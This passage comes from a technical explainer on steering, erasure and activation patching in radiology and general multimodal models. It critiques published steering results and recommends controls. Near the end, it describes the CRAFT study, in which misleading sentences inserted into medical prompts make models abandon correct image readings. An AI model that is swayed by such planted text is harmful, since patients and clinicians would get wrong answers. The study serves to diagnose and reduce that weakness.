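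Adding the direction for a different finding tests whether any push towards disease would have the same effect. If adding the fracture direction also makes the model report a pneumothorax, the pneumothorax direction may only represent "abnormal". The comparison should include both a similar finding and a dissimilar one, since directions for similar findings often overlap. Deng and colleagues made this comparison with emotions in a multimodal model, and each direction raised the logits of words for its own emotion most.

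Steering along a finding's direction may raise the score for the word "yes" directly, without any medical content. One test is to compare the direction with the unembedding vector for "yes", which the decoder multiplies by the final activation to get that word's logit. If the two are similar, or if adding the unembedding vector at the same place has the same effect, steering may just be promoting the word. Low similarity at an intermediate layer is only partly reassuring, because the remaining layers can turn a quite different vector into "yes". The gradient of the yes-minus-no score at the steered layer is a better comparison, since it points in the direction that raises the score fastest from there. Gao and colleagues used such gradients to isolate the part of their direction that changed the answer letters. This part made up only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but retained 96.3%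 of its effect on the original letters.

Asking a steered model unrelated questions can show whether steering has damaged it more generally. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, steered LLaVA, a general-purpose multimodal model, on questions about everyday photographs. A direction from "yes" to "no" changed 828 answers, while accuracy on counting questions and on open questions fell by only about two points. A direction from "white" to "black" was less precise. It added 441 "black" answers but removed only 98 "white" ones, so most of the new answers replaced something else, and accuracy on open questions fell from 71.1% to 58.4%. An investigator who counted only "black" answers would have missed both problems. For a pneumothorax direction, suitable unrelated questions would include which view the image shows, which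 side a pacemaker is on and whether there is a fracture.

When steering has no effect, the investigator needs to know that the steering code works. Luo and colleagues included a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, and it passed all their tests in two models. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also uses a run with α = 0, which should reproduce the original answers. Even if the code works, steering may fail because the direction is poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is less reliable when the differences between individual training examples point in inconsistent directions, and so their average describes few of them well.

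### Dose and response

Testing several values of α gives a dose-response curve. Near zero, the effect should grow with the size of α and change sign when α does. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reversing the direction shifted the preference by −3.90, nearly equal and opposite to the original 4.23. General damage to the model is less likely to produce this reversal, since it usually lowers performance whether α is positive or negative.

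Steering stops imitating the finding when the dose is too large. For pneumothorax in Harrison.Rad 1.5, the means of the positive and negative films are 1.2 standard deviations apart along the direction. A dose equal to that gap moves an average negative film to the positive mean. A dose five times as large moves the film 4.8 standard deviations past the positive mean, where there are practically no real films.

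Steering also shrinks the rest of the activation, including what it held about the image and the question, because most decoders rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose that *h* is at right angles to *d*. If α*d* is as long as *h*, the length of *h* after rescaling is 71% of the standard length (1/√2). If α*d* is five times as long, this falls to 20% (1/√26). The effect of steering therefore often rises and then falls as the dose increases.

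Deng and colleagues found that steering worked well at a strength of α = 1. At α = 5, adding the vector in the middle layers still produced the intended word, but adding it in the last layers often failed. The word's logit kept rising with α, so the drop in success shows up in the model's output but not in the logit.

### A controlled test with clinical notes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the most thoroughly controlled medical steering test so far, although it used only text. They grouped 8,617 discharge notes from the MIMIC-IV hospital database by main diagnosis code into 17 chapters of the ICD-9 disease classification, which are broad categories such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They then asked 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families to pick each note's chapter from a list labelled A to Q.

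For each chapter, they averaged the sparse autoencoder features of its notes, subtracted the average for the other notes, and converted the difference back into a direction. They averaged over all the tokens in a note, so the direction should contain little information about the answer letters. They then added or subtracted the direction for the note's true chapter at the last prompt token, trying each layer and five strengths, and chose the best combination on half of the notes. The table gives the change in the correct letter's probability on the other half. The last column gives this change minus the effect of random directions.

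| Model | Layer | α | Change in probability (95% interval) | Change minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 30 | 0.069 (0.065 to 0.072) | 0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 10 | 0.052 (0.048 to 0.056) | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 3 | 0.069 (0.065 to 0.074) | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 30 | 0.041 (0.036 to 0.045) | 0.057 |
| II-Medical-8B | 24 | 100 | 0.078 (0.070 to 0.087) | 0.064 |
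| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 100 | 0.006 (0.005 to 0.006) | 0.041 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 100 | 0.015 (0.012 to 0.019) | 0.011 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 100 | 0.006 (0.003 to 0.008) | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 100 | 0.002 (−0.001 to 0.004) | 0.033 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 100 | 0.001 (−0.001 to 0.004) | 0.000 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 100 | 0.019 (0.015 to 0.023) | 0.025 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use these directions, but the evidence is good for the Qwen models and mixed for the Gemma models. Two of the Gemma intervals include zero, and in MedGemma-4B-it the chapter direction did no better than random ones. The other eight models show a clear effect that also exceeds the random control. Gemma-3-27B-pt's score of 0.033 in the last column is weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because random directions lowered the correct letter's probability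 by 0.032 while the chapter direction hardly changed it.

The paper describes three more controls: directions from shuffled chapter labels, directions for the wrong chapter, and the unembedding vector of the correct letter. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.003 with the letters' unembedding vectors, and adding the letters' vectors didn't reproduce the effect. The paper gives no effect sizes for shuffled labels or wrong chapters on this task.

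The task has flaws. The notes still contained the discharge diagnosis, so a model could often answer by reading it. The prompt also listed the wrong code range beside 11 of the 17 chapter names. For example, the circulatory codes appeared next to "Sense Organs", so a model that relied on the codes would choose a different letter from one that relied on the names.

Seven of the 11 models responded best to the largest dose tested, so their curves may not have peaked yet, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the dose-response curve as an inverted U in every model. Qwen3-8B-Base does fit that description, with doses of 3, 10, 30 and 100 at one layer raising the probability by 0.006, 0.017, 0.038 and 0.003. For Gemma, even a dose of 100 may have been small. The typical difference between chapters was 666.6 in one experiment. If it is also in the hundreds at the steered layers, a dose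 of 100 is only a fraction of it, which could explain the weak results.

The choice of layer mattered much more for steering than for decoding. A single autoencoder feature separated the chapters almost equally well from the first layers onwards. In Qwen3-8B-Base, however, going from the weakest to the strongest injection changed the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others where the chapters were just as decodable. The best layers for steering were at roughly 60% to 85% of the depth in the Qwen models, but in the first quarter of the network in all six Gemma models. The Gemma result counts against Vaidyanathan and colleagues' inference that steering works best where a model turns its conclusions into an answer.

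They also steered three models while the models wrote out a diagnosis. Correct diagnoses rose by 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred notes. For Qwen3-8B-Base, 74 answers changed, with a net gain of about 18 correct ones, so as many as 28 may have gone from right to wrong. In all three models, the true chapter's direction worked best, followed by random directions and then the wrong chapter's direction. They chose each direction using the known diagnosis, so the gain doesn't show that steering can correct an error nobody has identified.

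### Comparing the vector with a real image

A statistically clear effect can still be much smaller than the effect of the finding itself. To compare them, an investigator can divide the change in a logit caused by the vector by the change caused by a real difference in the image:

ρ = (change from adding the vector) / (change from the image).

If replacing a normal film with one that shows a pneumothorax raises the logit by 4, and adding the vector to the model's activations on the normal film raises it by 1, then ρ is 0.25, which means the vector reproduces a quarter of the effect.

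Deng and colleagues calculated this ratio for six general-purpose multimodal models. For objects, they used pairs of images that were identical except that an object had been edited out of one. For styles, they used photographs and stylised versions of them. For emotions and abstract concepts such as "justice", they compared separate sets of images. The table gives the range of the ratio across the models and how often GPT-4o judged that the steered description expressed the concept at the best layer.

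| Type of concept | Ratio | Average success in text | Range of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.88–0.98 | 59% | 40–65% |
| Visual styles | 0.85–0.97 | 26% | 12–56% |
| Emotions | 0.85–0.94 | 75% | 56–90% |
| Abstract concepts | 0.78–0.88 | 25% | 16–36% |

The vectors reproduced most of the image's effect on the logit for every type, yet the success rates differ by a factor of three. Some of that difference may come from the test, which used a different prompt for each type and counted steering as successful even when the original description already expressed the concept and the steered one kept it. Deng and colleagues do not report results for random directions as a comparison.

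Deng and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger model in each of two families, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The ratio was higher in the larger model in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the other, and success in text was higher in six. For abstract concepts, steering worked over a wider range of layers in the larger model of both families. They conclude that bigger models use their extra depth to represent complex concepts, but two pairs of models are limited evidence for such a general claim.

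High ratios are weaker evidence than they seem if they come from late layers. At the last layer, a word's logit is close to a weighted sum of the activation, *w·h*. Adding the mean difference *v* raises the logit by *w·v*, which is also the average difference in logit between the positive and negative images, so the ratio is 1 whatever *v* represents. Deng and colleagues don't say which layer they used, or whether they computed the vectors and the ratios from separate images.

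A ratio also does not show the signs of its two parts. For abstract concepts in Gemma3-4B, another reported result implies that steering lowered the word's logit by at least 9 on average, even at the best layer. Unless that number is a misprint, the reported ratio of 0.84 is possible only if the real images lowered the logit too.

Pairs of X-rays that differ only in the finding are rare, so an investigator would usually have to compare groups of patients. If most of the X-rays with the finding also show a chest drain, the drain contributes to both the vector and the image effect, and the ratio can be close to 1 even if the direction mainly represents drains.

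Even with well-matched films, a high ratio and every control in place, steering shows only that moving the activation along this direction, at this layer and dose, can change the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. Deng and colleagues argue that their subtraction experiment does show this, because the model stopped mentioning objects that were still in the image. But they subtracted the same vector regardless of how much of the concept the activation contained, and subtracting it might suppress the object's name even if the model normally recognises the object by other means.

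## Reading a published steering test of 41 findings

Mall and colleagues steered Harrison.Rad 1.5 along the direction for each of their 41 findings and published the average effects. The model seems to respond to many of the directions, but the averages don't show how much of the response is specific to the finding.

### The design and the four classes

For each finding, they took cases without it and added

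Δ = strength × *s* × *d*

to the residual stream at every token position. Here *s* is the mean length of the activations, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as an average activation. They used strengths of −1, +1 and +2 and measured the change in a single logit, that of the first subword, or token, of the finding's name (such as "pneum" in "pneumothorax").

A finding passes the suppression test if its logit falls at −1, and the induction test if its logit rises at both +1 and +2. Findings that pass both are "bidirectional", those that pass only suppression are "subtractive", those that pass only induction are "additive", and those that pass neither are "none".

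Eight of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 bone and joint findings were bidirectional, including pacemaker, pulmonary oedema, cardiomegaly and fracture. The other 22 were subtractive, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and consolidation. No findings fell into the last two classes.

Mall and colleagues conclude that for a bidirectional finding the model "both reads the direction and writes to it", which makes the direction suitable for monitoring and intervention. They call the subtractive directions dependable for detecting and suppressing findings, but warn that using them to induce findings "should be confirmed against generated content rather than assumed".

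Steering can't support all of this. If adding *d* changes a logit, then later layers respond to *d*, which is what "reads" means here. The held-out films are needed to test whether the model writes to *d* when given a film with a real pneumothorax, and how well *d* detects the finding. A drop in a logit after subtracting the pneumothorax direction isn't evidence that the direction is a good detector.

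### Separating the two effects

Subtracting the direction lowered the logit of the finding's name for all 41 findings, but adding it at +1 also lowered the logit for 21 of them. Steering that only disrupts the model could produce the same result, because it would make the finding's name less likely whether the direction was added or subtracted.

Splitting each result into two parts makes this easier to see. With Δ₊ for the change at +1 and Δ₋ for the change at −1,

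sign-dependent part = (Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 2

shared part = (Δ₊ + Δ₋) / 2.

Disruption that is equal in both directions affects only the shared part. Mall and colleagues don't make this split. The last two columns below and the other calculations in this section are new, based on their published averages.

| Finding | −1 | +1 | +2 | Class | Sign-dependent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
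| Soft tissue swelling | −10.07 | +11.41 | +11.42 | Bidirectional | +10.7 | +0.7 |
| Fracture | −8.86 | +1.54 | +1.52 | Bidirectional | +5.2 | −3.7 |
| Pacemaker | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 | Bidirectional | +4.0 | +1.8 |
| Endotracheal tube | −1.02 | +0.91 | +0.50 | Bidirectional | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Spondylolisthesis | −9.56 | −0.73 | −1.10 | Subtractive | +4.4 | −5.1 |
| Pneumonia | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 | Subtractive | +2.5 | −1.4 |
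| Pneumothorax | −3.65 | −0.60 | −2.64 | Subtractive | +1.5 | −2.1 |
| Pleural effusion | −2.01 | −3.20 | −4.95 | Subtractive | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| Ankylosis (a fused joint) | −9.91 | −9.74 | −10.21 | Subtractive | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Atelectasis | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 | Subtractive | −1.5 | −5.9 |

Soft tissue swelling and ankylosis are at opposite extremes. Nearly all of the effect for soft tissue swelling depends on the sign, while the logit for ankylosis falls by almost 10 with either sign.

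The shared part is negative for 35 of the 41 findings and averages −1.4 for the chest and −4.1 for bones and joints. A direction with no sign-dependent effect would therefore usually pass the suppression test, so it means little that every finding passed.

The classes also put some findings in a misleading order. At a strength of 1, a finding shows the bidirectional pattern only if its sign-dependent part is larger than the magnitude of its shared part. Spondylolisthesis has a sign-dependent part of +4.4, larger than those of 10 of the 19 bidirectional findings, but it doesn't show the pattern because its shared part is so negative. Endotracheal tube shows the pattern with a sign-dependent part of only +1.0 because its shared part is close to zero.

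For five of the subtractive findings (atelectasis, pleural effusion, central venous catheter, bone cyst and lytic lesion), adding the direction at this dose lowers the logit more than subtracting it does. These directions therefore seem unreliable for suppression.

The shared part may include more than disruption. A real response may be lopsided, for instance if a logit has more room to fall than to rise. The shared part may also reflect a fall in every logit at once, which the difference between two logits would cancel. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer such differences but warn that they can mislead, since damage to a model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so appear to favour the right one. They suggest checking the individual logits too.

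### How strong the evidence for a real influence is

The sign-dependent part is positive for 36 of the 41 findings. With a random direction, it would be positive about half the time, because *d* and −*d* are equally likely. If the directions were random and the 41 results were independent, the chance of 36 or more positive signs would be less than one in a million.

The 41 results aren't independent, because many of the directions overlap. If every direction included a general "abnormal" component that made the model more likely to name any abnormality, most of the effects would be positive even if no direction were specific to its finding. The result is therefore good evidence that the directions have some systematic influence on the model, but weaker evidence that each influences its own finding.

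The size of the effect is harder to judge because Mall and colleagues tested no random directions of the same length. The +1.5 for pneumothorax would be impressive if such directions typically produced changes of 0.3, up or down, but unremarkable if they produced changes of 3. Results from other models aren't a reliable substitute for this test.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, a text-only model, towards or away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, steering with a random direction lowered the frequency of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering, which fits the idea that strong steering in any direction can suppress the target. The real direction still had a clear effect. At the lower of these two strengths, the frequency was 23.7 points higher than with the random direction when the real direction was added, and 17.8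 points lower when it was subtracted. The study used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two text-only models, Llama and Qwen, with vectors much larger than the natural changes in their activations, and compared these with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.824, while the four comparison vectors ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.544, but three vectors built for comparison had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175, so using it as the only control would have made the Qwen result look specific to the intended task. It is unknown whether Harrison.Rad 1.5 behaves more like Llama or Qwen.

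The closest medical comparison is a study of pneumonia. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026) steered three chest X-ray models and tested them on 624 children's films. They computed one direction from 30 films with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, another from written statements about pneumonia, and a third from "yes" and "no" phrasings with no disease content. They also tried 20 random vectors for each model and type of direction, at the same layer and dose.

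Steering MedGemma-4B along the pneumonia-text direction raised its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the accuracy of its positive calls, from 0.576 to 0.868. The "yes" direction raised it just as much, to 0.873. When Farina and colleagues used separate films to choose a threshold for each condition, MedGemma scored 0.891 without steering, and no direction reliably improved on that. For CheXOne-3B, the effects of all three directions were within or near the range of the random vectors' effects.

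The exception was NV-Reason-CXR-3B, whose F1 rose from 0.769 to 0.873 with steering along the direction computed from films, even after the threshold was adjusted. But 390 of the 624 test films showed pneumonia, so a program that answered "yes" to every film would also score 0.769. Before steering, the model also gave almost no probability to either "yes" or "no". Farina and colleagues therefore suggest that part of the gain came from getting the model to answer in the required form.

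### Separability and steering

A well-separated finding doesn't necessarily respond well to steering. The mean AUC is higher for the bidirectional findings than for the subtractive ones in the chest (0.93 vs. 0.82), but lower in bones and joints (0.87 vs. 0.92).

The three bone and joint findings with the highest AUCs are loose body (0.999), bone cyst (0.985) and osteomyelitis, a bone infection (0.969). Their sign-dependent parts are +0.1, −1.5 and +0.2. Fracture has the lowest AUC of the 24, at 0.800, yet its sign-dependent part is +5.2.

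The chest pattern may have more to do with overlap between the findings' directions than with separability. Consolidation, lung collapse and ground glass opacity (a hazy area in the lung) all have low AUCs, and their directions have cosines of 0.67 or more with the atelectasis direction. Adding the atelectasis direction might therefore raise the logit for "consolidation" or "collapse" while lowering the one for "atelectasis". Mall and colleagues publish only the logit for the finding they steered, so this can't be checked from their tables.

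### A very large dose

The doses are large enough to change what the test measures. If *d* is perpendicular to an activation, adding a vector of the same length along *d* turns the activation by 45 degrees, and adding one twice as long turns it by 63 degrees. The 12% step that Wang and colleagues used in their emotion experiments would turn it by about 7 degrees.

The real disturbance may be even larger if *s* is inflated by the massive spikes that Mall and colleagues mention at a few tokens. For example, if one activation in 500 were 500 times as long as the others, *s* would be about twice the ordinary length, and even the lowest dose would turn an ordinary activation by 63 degrees.

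In the bone and joint results, the dose seems to have already saturated the model. Doubling the strength from +1 to +2 changes the logit by a median of 0.07, and never by more than 0.5. Most likely, the vector added at +1 already outweighs most of what the activation held about the film and the question, so the later layers would receive nearly the same input for every film. This could also explain the large shared part, because steering in either direction would remove the information about the film or the question that had supported the logit. The chest findings are less saturated, with a median change of 0.51.

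Some findings might fall into a different class at a lower steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified language model that the probabilities of most tokens rise to a peak and then fall as the strength grows. Pneumonia's logit follows a similar pattern here. It rises by 1.09 at +1 but is 0.57 below its starting point at +2. Pneumonia is the only finding that passes induction at +1 and fails at +2, but others could have peaked below +1. The comparison is loose because Mall and colleagues measured logits, not probabilities. In the simplified model, a logit changes linearly with the strength, so it could never fall in both directions, as 21 of the logits do here.

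### A word is not a diagnosis

The first subword of a name often doesn't identify the finding. "Pleural effusion" and "pleural thickening" begin with the same word, so the rise of 1.64 after adding the thickening direction could equally reflect a shift towards "pleural effusion". "Joint effusion", "joint replacement" and "joint space narrowing" have the same problem.

Even the name of an unambiguous finding may start with an ambiguous word. The largest effect in either table is for soft tissue swelling, but the token tested is probably just "soft". One of the sample reports from Harrison.Rad 1.5 includes the phrase "soft tissues are unremarkable", so a higher logit for "soft" could be a step towards either reporting swelling or ruling it out.

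The position in the answer where the logit is measured also matters, and Mall and colleagues report neither the position nor the prompt. In one of their examples, the model's answer begins "The chest x-ray shows". If they measured the logit at the first word of such an answer, a finding's name would be very unlikely there, and even a rise of several logits might not change what the model writes.

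The suppression test has a more basic problem because its films don't show the finding. On a normal film, there is no correct report of a pneumothorax to suppress. Lowering the logit for the word might make the model less likely to write "no pneumothorax", which wouldn't suppress the finding in any useful sense. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes the same difficulty in steering MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. Most concepts were already absent from most samples, so the effect of negative steering was hard to measure. Steering also caused the model to invent or omit unrelated findings.

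A single logit would miss side effects of that kind. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026), steering another radiology model, RadVLM, removed a false report of cardiomegaly from one film. On a film with a slightly enlarged heart, the steered model still reported cardiomegaly but also invented a deformed vertebra, which the logit for "cardiomegaly" would not have shown. The model's score on GREEN, an automatic measure of errors in radiology reports, dropped from 1.00 to 0.50.

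### What is missing, and what would settle the question

Neither the full report nor the web version by Mall and colleagues includes a steering test that uses random directions, uses directions from shuffled labels, or pairs one finding's direction with another finding's name. Both also omit the steered layer, the number of films and any confidence intervals.

Some findings' classes may depend on those intervals. Endotracheal tube is classed as bidirectional because of an average rise of 0.50 at +2, which might not be distinguishable from zero. An average can also hide opposite effects on different films. The average change of −0.60 for pneumothorax at +1 could come from a small fall on every film, or from a large rise on some and a larger fall on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* therefore also measures the fraction of examples that steering moves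 the wrong way. Mall and colleagues could calculate this fraction from their existing results.

The most important addition is a set of random directions, each added and subtracted using the same films, layer, positions and doses. A hundred would show how large the sign-dependent part typically is by chance, but testing each finding separately would take more. With *N* random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*N* + 1), so a 5% test corrected for 41 findings needs at least 819. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 for each control and treats its comparison with their upper extreme as descriptive, not a significance test.

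As a second addition, Mall and colleagues could report each direction's effect on the names of all the findings in the same domain, scoring each whole name and not just its first subword. This would take little extra work, because every steered run already produces a logit for every token. It would show whether each direction mainly raises the score of its own finding or raises the scores of abnormalities in general.

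They would also need to score the written answers and repeat the test at smaller doses, including one equal to the gap between the average positive film and the average negative film. Some of the films should show the finding, so that there is a correct report to suppress. The evidence would be strongest if, at the natural dose, adding the pneumothorax direction made the model report a pneumothorax on normal films and subtracting it removed correct reports, while random directions and directions for other findings did not have these effects.

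## Removing or replacing the finding inside the model

Steering can show that a finding's representation is enough to change an answer. To test whether the model needs that representation, the investigator removes it while the model processes films it otherwise reads correctly. If the answer stays correct, the model didn't need the representation at that point in the network. If the answer changes, the investigator still has to rule out that the removal damaged the model's processing more generally.

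### Erasing a direction

The simplest form of erasure removes the part of an activation *h* that lies along the unit-length direction *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h·d*)*d*.

Steering adds the same vector to every film, whereas erasure subtracts a different amount from each to bring every projection to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose the projections average 12 for films with a pneumothorax and 10 for films without. Erasure then moves the positive films by an average of 12, six times the distance to the normal ones, and the answer may change only because the model received a value that no film produces. Setting the projection to 10 instead gives the model the value of an average normal film. Setting it to the average of all the films removes the distinction without favouring either answer.

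A finding can remain decodable even after the investigator erases a direction that separated it perfectly. In the earlier two-number example, *x*₁ = *s* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*, where *s* is the finding and *n* is noise. A classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right. Erasing its direction leaves both numbers equal to *s*/2 + *n*, and a new classifier can still reach an AUC of 0.64.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed such leftovers with iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing. This guarantees that the classifiers found along the way no longer work, but the evidence that no other linear classifier would work is that the last one trained failed. In the example, two rounds leave (0, 0), so the method also removes the noise *n*, which a later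 layer might have used for something else.

LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. They proved that a linear classifier trained with any of the usual loss functions can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the two groups have the same mean activation. Let δ be the difference between the group means, μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and *w* = Σ⁻¹δ. For a finding that is either present or absent, LEACE computes

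*h*′ = *h* − [*w*·(*h* − μ) / (*w*·δ)] δ.

LEACE measures the finding with a linear classifier, whose weights are *w*, and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the example, this leaves (*n*, *n*), which is the activation without *s*. Projecting out the difference of means also makes the group means equal, but it leaves (0, *n*) and so removes more than the finding. Of all the linear ways to make the means equal, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

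The guarantee holds exactly for the films used to calculate the means, but only approximately for new ones. It also doesn't cover non-linear classifiers. For example, if an activation is 0 on every normal film and −1 or +1 equally often on positive films, both groups have a mean of 0, but the absolute value still identifies the finding. Later layers are non-linear, so they could also use the absolute value.

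Another weakness of erasing the finding at one layer is that the next layer may copy it from the image positions again. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) prevented this kind of copying in general-purpose multimodal models. At every text position, they projected a direction out of the output of each layer and of the attention and feed-forward blocks inside it. They tested ten sparse autoencoder features associated with spatial relations in PaliGemma 2, removing one at a time. Accuracy on questions about those relations fell by 12.3 points on average, while accuracy on general image questions never fell by more than one point.

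The average is probably too high for a typical feature, because these ten had the largest drops, and Batra and colleagues tested each one on images that activated it strongly. A direction learned at one layer may represent something else at another layer. The small effect on general questions makes broad damage unlikely, but a radiology team would need its own controls, such as questions about other findings on the same film.

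### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstration that a probe can decode information that a model does not need for its predictions. The study used iterative nullspace projection to erase one grammatical property at a time from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Probes could tell well above chance where a phrase began or ended, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Erasing parts of speech reduced it sharply. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy was a poor guide to the damage caused by erasure.

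They also erased equal numbers of random directions. They needed this control because erasing some properties meant removing hundreds of directions, and removing that many at random also ruined much of BERT's performance.

A recent study of BAGEL, a general-purpose model that can interpret and generate images, shows both problems. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports that one direction from the model's image-interpreting pathway distinguished spatial from logical text questions with about 73% accuracy, but erasing it had no selective effect on spatial questions. Erasing a 16-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial questions and by 32.3 points on the control tasks. BAGEL evidently uses something in that subspace, but the result is not evidence that it is specifically spatial.

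Canby and colleagues (2024) tested the reliability of such interventions by measuring completeness (how thoroughly a method changes the intended property) and selectivity (how well it leaves other properties alone). Every method they examined sacrificed some of one for the other. Methods that blank out a property were almost always less reliable than methods that change it to a different value. For a pneumothorax, this favours replacing the representation with one from a normal film over erasing it.

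### Activation patching with a pair of films

Activation patching makes such a replacement. The investigator needs two films that match as closely as possible except that one shows the finding. The procedure takes three runs with the same question:

1. Run the model on the film with the pneumothorax and store its activations.
2. Run it on the normal film and record *L*, the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit.
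3. Run it on the normal film again, but replace one activation with the stored one and let the later layers continue from there.

The share of the difference that the replacement recovers is

(*L* after patching − *L* on the normal film) / (*L* on the pneumothorax film − *L* on the normal film).

The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which *L* is +3 on the pneumothorax film and −2 on the normal film.

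| Part replaced in the normal run (invented example) | *L* | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 8 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Last token, layer 16 | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| Last token, layer 16, only the component along *d* | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Last token, final layer | +3.0 | 1.0 |

By layer 16, the last token holds much of the information that distinguishes the two films, and half of that information's effect comes through the finding's direction. The direction alone isn't enough to change the answer to "yes". The result in the last row is guaranteed, because the logits depend only on the activation that the investigator copied.

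These runs test sufficiency. A test of necessity copies activations in the other direction, from the normal film into the run on the pneumothorax film. If replacing the same layer-16 activation lowers *L* from +3 to +2, it removes only 20% of the gap, even though the activation can supply 60% of it when copied into the normal run. The loss may be smaller because later layers extract the finding from the image positions again.

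Patching copies everything that differs between the films. If the pneumothorax film shows a chest drain and the normal film doesn't, patching may transfer information about the drain as well as the pneumothorax. Two films of the same patient will also differ in position and exposure. Editing one film to create the other avoids many of these differences, provided the model processes the edited film as it would a real one.

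### CRAFT: heads that follow misleading text

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used both replacement and removal on medical questions to study why a misleading sentence in the prompt can make a model abandon a correct reading of an image. They removed attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between token positions, rather than directions for findings. Their two main models were Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, and InternVL3.5 4B, a general-purpose one. Each has 1,152 heads, with 32 in each of its 36 layers.

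The questions came from VQA-RAD and SLAKE and had two possible answers. The researchers kept questions that a model answered correctly without the misleading sentence, then inserted the sentence at the start of the prompt, before the question or just before the answer. They measured the model's preference for the wrong answer as

δ = log P(wrong) − log P(right).

They first looked for the relevant layers. They stored activations from a run with the same image and harmless text, then copied them into the misleading run, one layer at a time, at eight tokens around the answer position. With δ₀ for the harmless run, δ₁ for the misleading run and δₗ for the misleading run after patching layer *l*, the score for that layer is

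*S*(*l*) = |δ₁ − δ₀| − |δₗ − δ₀|.

A high score means the replacement moves the preference back towards the value it has without the misleading sentence. Scores were high across layers 12 to 17 in Hulu-Med and 14 to 20 in InternVL. High scores near the end of the network are less informative, for the same reason as in the last row of the invented example.

They then reduced the output of one head at a time almost to zero. They selected heads for which this weakened the preference for the wrong answer but only slightly lowered accuracy on questions without misleading text. When the misleading sentence came before the question on VQA-RAD, this left 6 heads in Hulu-Med and 10 in InternVL, under 1% of the total. The table shows how often the models followed the misleading text on held-out questions.

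| Model and benchmark | Position of the sentence | No removal | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med, VQA-RAD | Start of prompt | 33.3% | 33.6% | 15.4% |
| | Before question | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| | Before answer | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| InternVL, VQA-RAD | Start of prompt | 30.3% | 34.3% | 9.1% |
| | Before question | 21.7% | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| | Before answer | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
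| Hulu-Med, SLAKE | Start of prompt | 19.2% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| | Before question | 19.2% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
| | Before answer | 87.7% | 91.0% | 46.3% |
| InternVL, SLAKE | Start of prompt | 12.7% | 18.2% | 6.7% |
| | Before question | 8.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| | Before answer | 16.4% | 23.7% | 5.8% |

Removing the selected heads helped in all twelve settings, and in two of them the rate fell by 41 points. Removing random heads usually made results worse, so general disruption doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the selected heads also reduced the share of free-text answers on VQA-RAD that repeated the misleading claim, from 39.6% to 21.8% for Hulu-Med and from 36.8% to 13.2% for InternVL.

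It is less clear that the selection procedure works because it measures each head's effect on the misleading text. In InternVL, with the misleading sentence before the question, Zhu and colleagues also tried choosing ten heads only because removing them did little harm on clean questions. This lowered the rate to 7.4%, the same as the full procedure. In Hulu-Med, choosing heads this way had almost no effect, so measuring their effect on the misleading text did matter there.

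According to an appendix, the researchers kept only questions where the misleading sentence reversed the answer. If so, every figure in the "No removal" column should be 100%.

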